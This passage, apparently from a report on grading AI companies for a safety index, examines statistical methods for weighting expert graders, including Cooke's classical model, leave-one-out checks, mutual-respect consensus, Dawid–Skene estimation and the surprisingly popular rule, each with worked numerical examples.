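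If a panel member used to work at one of the companies, letting her grade only the others removes the direct conflict of interest. But if she is a strict grader, her old employer benefits because she lowers only the other companies' scores. A better arrangement would let her check the evidence sheets and answer graders' questions without giving any grades. The panel would get much of her knowledge, though she could still influence the grades by what she chose to mention, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent her from sharing what matters most.

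### Leaving out one grader at a time

A simple way to find out how much a result depends on any one person is to recalculate it without each grader in turn. Here are invented grades from five people for three companies, with the averages that remain when each person is left out:

| Grader | X | Y | Z | X without grader | Y without grader | Z without grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
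| 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.08 | 2.35 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 1.00 |

With all five graders, Y leads X by 2.28 to 2.20. Y still leads if any one of Graders 1 to 4 is left out, but without Grader 5, X leads by 0.40. Z comes last every time. The organisers can therefore be confident about third place, but first place depends on Grader 5, so they should read her reasons before deciding whether to trust Y's lead.

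Publishing all these averages would reveal individual grades. For example, multiplying Y's full average by five gives a total of 11.4, and multiplying its average without Grader 5 by four gives 7.7, so Grader 5 gave Y a 3.7. An organiser who has promised confidentiality could instead publish only the number of graders, out of five, whose removal changes the order.

This test can miss a shared leaning. If Graders 1 to 4 belong to the same camp, leaving out one of them makes little difference because the other three grade similarly. Organisers should therefore also leave out whole groups, such as everyone from one research centre, one country or one side of the argument about extreme risks.

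## Can experts be weighted by their measured accuracy?

An organiser who can't tell which graders understand a domain could test them. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a way to do this that became known as the classical model. Experts first answer *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Their results determine how much weight each expert gets on questions nobody can check. Researchers have used the method to study melting ice sheets, volcanic hazards and foodborne disease.

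### From answers to weights

In one study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. Each expert gave three numbers, believing there was a 5% chance that the true figure was below the first, a 50% chance that it was below the second (the expert's median) and a 95% chance that it was below the third. The true figure was 200 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

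The three numbers create four intervals. Over many questions, the truth should fall into a well-calibrated expert's intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from these. With N seed questions,

T = 2N × the sum, over the four intervals, of s × ln(s/p)

where s is the share of true answers that fell into an interval and p is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which comes from a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

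Suppose there are ten seed questions, and Expert A's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers. The three nonzero terms are 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047 and 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.053. They add up to 0.075, so T is 20 × 0.075 = 1.5, and A's calibration score is 0.68. For Expert B the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4. The sum is 1.363, T is 27.3, and the score is about 5 in a million. B is badly overconfident, because eight of the ten answers fall outside ranges that should have contained nine of them.

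An expert who gives enormous ranges doesn't get a top score either. If all ten answers fall inside her 90% ranges, with five above her medians and five below, she scores 0.55, which is lower than A's score, because about one answer in ten should fall outside a 90% range.

Very wide ranges also lower an expert's score on the second measure, the information score. For each question, the organiser takes the smallest range that includes every expert's numbers and the true answer, and widens it by 10% at each end. The expert's score for that question is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four intervals, where r is the share of the widened range that an interval covers. The information score is the average over all the questions. If the widened range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles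 the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information if her calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) explains that some cut-off is necessary for experts to score best by stating what they really believe, but the theory doesn't determine its value. Organisers often use 5%, or drop the worst-calibrated experts one by one and keep whichever group gets the highest combined score on the seed questions.

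Here are the weights for A, B and a third expert, C, before any cut-off:

| Expert | Answers per interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.376 | 87% |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 13% |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.15 | 0.000006 | 0.001% |

B's narrow ranges add little to B's weight, because experts' information scores differ by small factors, while their calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more. A 5% cut-off would exclude B and keep C.

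If expert A gave a company's safety framework a D, expert B gave it a B and expert C gave it a B−, the plain average would be 2.23, a C. The weighted average would be 1.22, a D, because expert A has almost all the weight.

### How much of the weight is luck?

Even experts of equal skill get very different weights by chance. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If seven such experts have independent scores, the lowest will average 1/8, the next 2/8, and so on up to 7/8. If their information scores are equal, the highest scorer would get about 25% of the weight and the lowest less than 4%.

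Ten questions are also too few to detect moderate overconfidence reliably. Someone whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of the answers still has a 15% chance of missing at most one of the ten. Nane and Cooke accept that the test detects only large differences with so few questions, but they say differences between experts are usually large.

*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that, in the same studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

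In practice, one expert often gets all the weight. In 14 of the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke list identical scores for the weighted panel and its best member. One of these panels had 21 experts, so the answers of 20 of them did not affect the result.

A variant called item weights reduces this problem slightly. It uses each expert's information score on each question, so a biologist who gives a narrow range on a virology question and a wide one on a legal question counts for more on the virology question. This would suit a panel whose members know different things, but it depends on experts recognising the limits of their knowledge, which Nane and Cooke note they don't always do.

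### The dispute over the evidence

In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 studies, with between 4 and 77 experts each, and found that performance weights did better than equal weights. Robert Clemen, whose review of forecast combinations had found simple averages hard to beat, objected that they had tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which would tend to favor performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the weights were also set and judged by the same formula, calibration times information.

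Clemen reanalysed 14 of the studies. He left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 studies. If neither method were better, they would do so in 9 or more about 21% of the time by chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better. When they extended it to 40, they found no significant difference.

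Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well and get equal weights, so the panel's probability of heads is 50%. Now remove one tail. The first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel's probability of heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The panel is then tested on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite mistake. The objection is sound, but the distortion is greatest when the experts have done about equally well, which is when there is least to gain from weighting them.

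Later tests held back several questions at once. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions into one set for calculating the weights and another for testing them. Colson and Cooke applied the same code to 33 newer studies. They preferred divisions that use 80% of the questions to set the weights, since weights based on only a few answers are unstable. Cooke and colleagues then extended that analysis to 49 studies, including the earlier 33:

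| Test on held-back questions | Studies | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every division | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions set the weights | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, the same method | 49 | 42 |

A record of 42 out of 49 is very unlikely to be luck, but the size of the advantage is less impressive. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the weighted panel's combined score was typically 3.36 times that of the equally weighted panel on the questions that set the weights, but only 1.44 times on held-back questions. In one study, weighting more than halved the score.

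The advantage also comes entirely from narrower ranges. On held-back questions, the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss for a large gain in information, which is reasonable for a flood engineer who needs a usable range. But the Index's graders give one letter with no range around it, so it matters more to them whether weighting brings a single best estimate closer to the truth.

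On 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues compared the plain average of the experts' medians with the median of their combined probability distributions, using either equal or performance weights. The plain average's typical error was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight combination and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted one, so weighting by performance reduced the error by a factor of only 1.13 (1.65/1.46). Most of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges and combining their distributions before taking the median. In the Salmonella example, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to 200 with either kind of weights.

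Eggstaff and colleagues found more support for weighting. The weighted panel's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back questions. But those predictions reuse a limited set of seed questions in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) is the newest comparison on this body of data. It set weights with one measure of calibration and judged the resulting panels with others. Four of the five measures favoured performance weights over equal weights. The fifth did not, but it overlooks some biases, such as consistently guessing too low. These results partly answer the complaint that performance weights beat equal weights only when judged by the formula used to set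 them.

### Does skill carry over to the next question?

Weights are useful only if people who do well on some questions also do well on others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the panel's members, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. If skill didn't carry over between questions, real panels would look like shuffled ones. In Nane and Cooke's version of the test, the real panel's average calibration score was above the median for its shuffled versions in 42 of 49 studies. So some experts are better than others, at least within one study and one field.

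Still, experts on the same panel tend to err in the same direction. Nane and Cooke took data from a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and looked at where the truth fell within each expert's range. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained 2%. The 2% understates how much experts differ, because an expert who is too high as often as too low looks average. But the 55% means that on many questions nearly all the experts were too high or nearly all were too low, and reweighting them can do little to correct that.

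Related seed questions also distort the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) points out that the calibration score treats seed questions as independent, although organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If one unexpected event moves all the answers, an expert can fail ten questions because of a single mistake. In simulations with strongly related questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

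### Seed questions for a safety panel

A company's grade for Risk Assessment has no answer key. Nobody will announce in 2027 that the right grade was a C+. Seed questions for the AI Safety Index would therefore have to ask about something related that can be checked, such as test results that an evaluator has not yet published. Here is one possibility for each domain:

| Domain | Possible seed question | What it fails to measure |
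|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | What share of an outside evaluator's hacking tasks did the company's new model solve? | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Current Harms | How many incidents with the company's products will a public database record in the next six months? | How serious they are, and how many go unreported |
| Safety Frameworks | How many of ten dated commitments will the companies keep on time? | Whether keeping them makes anyone safer |
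| Existential Safety | What share of planted sabotage attempts will a monitoring method catch in a forthcoming study? | Whether it would work on systems more capable than people |
| Governance & Accountability | How many of the nine companies will have a public whistleblowing policy by a set date? | Whether the policy would protect an employee who used it |
| Information Sharing | How many of the 100 indicators will the company meet in the next Foundation Model Transparency Index? | Whether what it discloses is true |

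Some evidence suggests that questions like these detect knowledge of a subject. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical institute with their students. On technical questions, the teachers did significantly better on both calibration and information.

But every question in the table is about what will happen or what a test found, while a grader has to judge whether those results are good enough. A grader might predict a model's score on a hacking test to within two points and still not notice that the test is too easy. Seed questions also don't measure how harshly she grades or how much weight she gives each indicator.

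Calibration may not be the most useful skill to test. Nane and Cooke describe two imaginary weather forecasters, each making 1,000 forecasts. The first is well calibrated, so it rains on 35% of the days when she says 35%, and her other forecasts are equally reliable. The second is badly calibrated. It rains on only 1% of the days when he gives a figure below 50%, and on 99% of the days when he gives one above. The Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors, gives him 0.18 and her 0.34, where lower is better. Nane and Cooke regard this as a defect of the Brier score. For ranking companies, though, the second forecaster is more useful, because he can tell wet days from dry ones and an organiser could correct his percentages afterwards.

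Measuring the experts' accuracy would also take considerable time. With ten questions in each of six domains, an expert who grades every domain would have to provide 180 numbers. The graders in winter 2025 had ten days for the whole job. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) identifies this as the main trade-off, because more questions give a better measure of the experts but take more of their time.

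Questions about future events also take months to resolve. The institute could ask them in one edition and use the results in the next, but its panel has changed every time. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which studies surveys of inflation forecasters, notes that weights based on past errors are sensitive to such turnover. The panel's small size is another reason not to weight by past accuracy. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026), past performance generally played a larger role in the best weights as the pool grew from 5 forecasters to 15 and then 50.

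Questions about unpublished test results could be scored immediately, but someone would have to supply the results in confidence, and a grader with friends at the company or the evaluator might already know them. Graders could also ask an AI system for the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 entries now rank above the best human forecasters on the preliminary leaderboard of its forecasting benchmark. Unless graders answer under supervision, differences in their scores may reflect only who used the better AI system.

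*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same institute's monthly panel surveys, in which AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers make forecasts about AI research and the companies doing it. The Index could put the same questions to its graders and compare their answers with those of a much larger group.

### A tournament on existential risk

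Accuracy is hardest to measure in Existential Safety, where the outcome that matters may never occur or may leave nobody to score the forecasts. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test of whether accuracy on short-term questions can settle disagreements about existential risk. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other.

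According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. It also reports that the two groups' views barely converged despite structured debate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

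| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more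 accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that recent trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining people's forecasts helped more than picking the right group would have.

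Short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This limits what performance weights could have achieved, because

weighted average = plain average + (covariance of weights and estimates) / (average weight)

If the people who get more weight don't hold different views from the rest, the second term is zero and weighting changes nothing. Weights that rose steadily with accuracy would have left the tournament's average estimate of extinction risk nearly where it was. Weights as concentrated as the classical model's could have moved it a lot, but the result would have depended mostly on which individual happened to rank first for accuracy.

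The experts foresaw AI progress better and also consider AI more dangerous, but their better forecasts are weak grounds for giving them more weight on AI alone. The four AI results all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so as a test of judgment they are closer to one seed question than to four. Someone can also be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep control of it. The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030.

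## What can stand in for a track record?

An organiser who can't score graders on questions with known answers needs some other sign of who is likely to be right. She could look at the graders' credentials, ask them to assess themselves and each other, or study patterns in their answers.

### Credentials

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether highly regarded experts are more accurate. Its six workshops in Australia and New Zealand included 123 people from medicine, ecology and related fields. After briefly introducing themselves, the participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the answers and answered again.

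People agreed closely about who the best experts were. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, even though most people in some groups were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. But the colleagues' ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy of the final answers. The six correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant.

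Groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to reveal a weak relationship, though. Five of the six correlations favoured the higher-status experts, and their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.18. Status is probably related to accuracy, but a correlation of 0.18 explains only 3% of the differences in accuracy between people. These groups also included relative novices. The Index's panel members differ less in status, so status would probably predict their accuracy even less well.

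Other studies disagree about which credentials matter, if any:

- *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear differences in accuracy by title, employer or age among 76 people who answered questions about natural resources. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated.
- *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that forecasters did slightly worse in their own specialty. Their Brier score (where higher is worse) was 0.61 there and 0.52 elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about their own specialty, unlike the medical researchers in Boudreau's experiment, who marked it down.
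- *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, more than any other group. Years of work experience made no significant difference.

The wound-care qualification trained people to make much the same judgment that the test required, but no qualification does that for grading AI companies. Burgman and colleagues also point out that experience improves judgment when feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters. Index graders don't get that kind of feedback.

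### Self-rated competence

Graders' ratings of their own competence may be a better guide to which domains they understand than their CVs are. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) tested this idea at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, they calculated a group's answer from the members' estimates and self-ratings. Brockhoff notes in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* that some organisations went on to use self-ratings as weights in their forecasts.

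These weights rise with confidence as well as knowledge. Suppose a modest biologist rates her competence at 3 out of 5 and gives a company's biological testing a D (1.0), while a confident generalist rates his at 5 and gives it a B (3.0). The plain average is 2.0. Weighting by self-rating gives (3 × 1.0 + 5 × 3.0)/8, or 2.25, further from the biologist's grade.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments on Delphi, a procedure in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated facts such as how many votes John F. Kennedy won in Texas in 1960. In several of the experiments, they also rated their confidence or competence, usually from 1 to 5. Dalkey expected the students with the highest ratings to be more accurate than the whole group, but this prediction failed "in every case".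 The correlation between self-rating and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups.

RAND's later experiments were more favourable to the idea, showing that choosing subgroups by self-rating could improve estimates by much more than anonymous feedback did.

The group's average self-rating was more useful than individual ratings. The group's error tended to be smaller on questions where the students felt surer on average. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) reports a correlation between average rating and error of −0.46 on general-knowledge questions and −0.60 on 32 forecasts by 151 students. The amount of disagreement also helps indicate how far off the group is. On questions where Dalkey's students gave themselves an average of 3 or more, the group's answer was typically wrong by a factor of 1.15 if individual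 answers were close together, but by a factor of almost 5 if they were far apart.

Averaging probably helps because differences in people's general confidence partly cancel out, leaving their shared sense of how hard the question is. The Index could therefore ask graders to rate their competence in each domain and publish the averages. If the panel rated itself at 4 for Existential Safety and 2 for Risk Assessment, readers would know to trust the Risk Assessment grade less. Brockhoff advises some caution, because RAND's students answered questions of fact and could compare all the questions before rating themselves.

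### Letting graders weight each other

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a committee could reach agreement by repeatedly averaging its members' opinions. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed the idea into a theory of rational consensus. *Consensus through respect* (Wagner 1978) applied the theory to groups that have to agree on numbers. Each member divides a total weight of 1 among everyone on the committee, including herself. She then replaces her opinion with the average of everyone's opinions, using her weights. The members repeat this with the same weights until their opinions stop changing.

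Suppose a security expert, a lawyer and an alignment researcher grade a company's Risk Assessment. They give it a D (1.0), a B (3.0) and a C (2.0), and all three give the security expert a good deal of weight:

| Grader | Weight on security expert | On lawyer | On researcher | First grade | After one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security expert | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
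| Lawyer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| Researcher | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.70 | 1.58 |

For example, the lawyer's grade after one round is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.70. All three grades eventually settle at 1.52, a D+, whereas the plain average of the first grades is a C. The final grade is a weighted average of the first grades, with 59% of the weight on the security expert, 11% on the lawyer and 30% on the researcher. These shares depend only on the weights the members chose. Each person's share is the average of the weights the members give her, with each member's weight counted in proportion to that member's own share.

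In Governance & Accountability, the same people would choose different weights. Suppose the security expert puts 0.2 on himself, 0.6 on the lawyer and 0.2 on the researcher. The lawyer puts 0.8 on herself and 0.1 on each of the others. The researcher puts 0.1 on the security expert, 0.5 on the lawyer and 0.4 on himself. The lawyer's share is now 73%. If the three again gave a D, a B and a C, they would settle at 2.62, a C+.

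The method can give more weight to members with domain competence without an answer key, but only if the members can recognise that competence in each other. Burgman's workshops suggest that they mostly recognise seniority. Mutual weights would then reflect reputation rather than knowledge, and the repeated averaging would give extra influence to people whom other well-regarded people respect. On a panel of AI experts, many of whom have worked together, the weights might also reflect friendship or a shared outlook.

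A stubborn member can also gain too much influence. If the lawyer put 0.9 on herself in Risk Assessment and 0.05 on each of the others, her share would rise from 11% to 50% and the final grade from 1.52 to 2.18, even though she had learned nothing about testing. Organisers can prevent this by using only the weights that members give each other. But if a panel has two camps that give each other no weight, each camp will settle on its own grade, and organisers can't fix that.

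*Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) concludes that models of this kind have problems with disagreements about unknown facts but are promising for disagreements that aren't factual. The Index involves both kinds of disagreement. Whether a hacking test is too easy is a factual question, and a grader isn't right about it just because colleagues respect him. How much lobbying should count towards a grade is partly a question of values, and mutual weighting could be a fair way for graders to agree on the weights of indicators.

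### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Accurate graders tend to agree because they are all close to the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) used this to estimate how often people make mistakes in recording patient information when nobody knows the correct entries. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each person's error rates from those answers, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to people with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

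A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three graders answer many yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently and are equally good at recognising both answers. If one is right with probability p and another with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Writing a for 2p − 1 and b for 2q − 1 turns this into

chance of agreement = (1 + ab) / 2

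Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives ab. If Grader 1 agrees with Grader 2 on 74% of the questions and with Grader 3 on 66%, and Graders 2 and 3 agree on 62%, then ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.24. So a² = ab × ac / bc = 0.64 and a = 0.8, which means Grader 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Grader 2 and 70% for Grader 3.

This works well with a thousand questions but not with nine companies. On nine questions, we would expect Graders 1 and 2 to agree about 6.7 times, Graders 1 and 3 about 5.9 times, and Graders 2 and 3 about 5.6 times. Rounded to 7, 6 and 6, these counts would give Grader 1 an accuracy of 87%. But if Grader 3 had agreed with Grader 1 instead of Grader 2 on one question, the counts would be 7, 7 and 5, and the formula would give Grader 1 an accuracy of 133%.

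Letter grades make the shortage of data worse. The full method estimates how often each grader gives each letter for every possible true grade. With 13 letters, that takes 156 error rates per grader and 1,092 for a panel of seven, but seven people grading nine companies produce only 63 grades per domain. Merging the letters into "good", "weak" and "failing" cuts the number of error rates to 42, which is still too many. Combining all six domains would supply more grades, but it would assume that each grader is equally accurate in every domain, and the organiser wants the weights because graders' accuracy differs between domains.

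When most companies fail, agreement is even weaker evidence of skill. The Future of Life Institute gave six of the nine companies an F for Existential Safety in 2026, so someone who failed every company without reading the sheets would have matched the panel on those six.

The method also penalises a lone expert who is right. Suppose seven graders judge whether nine companies' hacking tests would reveal a dangerous ability. Six of them are impressed by the long test reports and say yes for five companies. The seventh, a security specialist, sees that those five companies' tests are too easy and says no. All seven agree about the other four companies. If the method starts from the majority's answers and estimates one accuracy per grader, it gives the six an accuracy of 100% and the specialist four out of nine, or 44%. Her weight, log(0.44/0.56), is negative, so her "no" would count slightly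 in favour of "yes". The method assumes that graders make mistakes independently, so it treats the six graders' shared mistake as strong evidence.

### Giving graders the same case twice

A grader who gives the same evidence a B in May and a D in June can't be right both times. James Shanteau and David Weiss built a measure of expertise on this idea and named it the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) ratio, partly after the statistician William Cochran. *Criteria for performance evaluation* gives it as

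CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination means giving different grades to different cases, and inconsistency means giving different grades to the same case. Both have to be measured because it is easy to do well on one alone. Someone who gives every company a C is perfectly consistent, and someone who grades at random will often give different companies different grades.

Weiss and Shanteau left open how to measure the two parts. One option is to divide the variance of a grader's average grades for the different cases by the variance of her repeated grades for the same case. Suppose three graders each mark three disguised dossiers twice:

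| Grader | Dossier X | Dossier Y | Dossier Z | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0, 2.7 | 2.0, 2.3 | 1.0, 0.7 | 1.03 | 0.045 | 23 |
| 2 | 2.3, 1.7 | 2.0, 2.3 | 1.7, 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.7 | 2.0, 2.3 | 3.0, 2.7 | 1.03 | 0.045 | 23 |

Grader 2 barely distinguishes the dossiers and is inconsistent, so the organiser should doubt his grades. But Graders 1 and 3 have the same ratio even though they rank the dossiers in opposite orders. Grader 3 might be rewarding the longest safety documents. A high ratio shows that a grader is applying some standard consistently, but not that the standard has anything to do with safety.

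Repeated cases are also hard to arrange because a grader will remember details such as a company testing its model on 350 virology questions. Staff would have to rewrite the dossiers and wait some weeks before using them again. An estimate of inconsistency based on three pairs of grades could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The dossiers suggested earlier for measuring severity could also be used for this test if graders marked some of them twice. The results could reveal a careless grader but would be too imprecise to set weights.

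### Asking what the others will say

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find a well-informed minority from a single question. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what percentage of others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the *surprisingly popular* answer.

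The paper's main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also know that most others will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict that many people will say yes. Fewer people say yes than the average prediction, so the rule picks the correct answer, "no".

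A safety panel could ask whether a company's tests would reveal whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose five of seven graders say yes and expect 90% of the panel to agree. The other two know that the tests leave out the hardest laboratory steps, so they say no and expect 75% of the panel to say yes. On average, the graders predict that 86% will say yes, but only 71% do, so the surprisingly popular answer is no.

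Suppose 90% of experts would say yes if the tests were good enough, and 60% would still say yes if they weren't, because the reports look impressive either way. A majority vote gives "yes" in both cases. If both cases are equally likely at the outset, an expert who leans towards yes should put the chance that the tests are good enough at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of experts will say yes. An expert who leans towards no should put that chance at 20% and predict 66%. If the tests aren't good enough, about 60% actually say yes, which is below both predictions, so the rule picks "no". If they are, about 90% say yes, which is above both predictions, so the rule picks "yes".

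Chance matters more on a small panel. With seven such graders, the rule would be right 85% of the time, compared with 64% for a majority vote. But these ideal graders know exactly how many experts would say yes in each case, which real graders can only guess.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Its advantage was largest on state capitals (48% fewer errors) and smaller on general knowledge (14% fewer). When art professionals judged whether a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this bias by requiring only about 25% of the votes for a verdict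 of "expensive".

Most of the groups had between 20 and 51 members. The smallest were groups of 12 and 13 dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and even those were almost twice the size of the Index's panel. On a panel of seven, one mistaken person can overturn a correct verdict. Suppose six graders say yes and expect 95% of the panel to say yes, while the seventh says no and expects 80% to say yes. The average prediction is then 93%, but only 86% of the panel said yes. The rule picks "no" only because the six slightly overestimated how much the panel agreed.

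Graders can also manipulate the rule by deliberately predicting too few votes for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this. A small panel would be safer treating a surprising result as a reason to ask the minority for its evidence, and leaving the verdict unchanged until the others have read it.

### What a panel of seven could manage

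Credentials require no extra work, but the Future of Life Institute already uses them to choose graders and match them to domains. Using them again as weights would mostly count the same information twice. Here are the other substitutes, from most to least feasible for seven people grading nine companies in six domains:

| Substitute | Extra work for each grader | What the panel could learn |
|---|---|---|
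| Self-ratings | Up to 6 ratings | Which domains the panel as a whole knows least about |
| Predicting others' answers | One prediction per question | Which verdicts an informed minority might dispute |
| Repeated cases | About 6 short dossiers per domain | Whether anyone grades carelessly |
| Mutual weighting | Up to 36 ratings of colleagues | Whom the panel respects, which may not be who is right |
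| Dawid–Skene | None for the existing grades, but hundreds of further judgments for reliable estimates | Almost nothing from nine companies |

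## Do Delphi and IDEA improve on separate grades?

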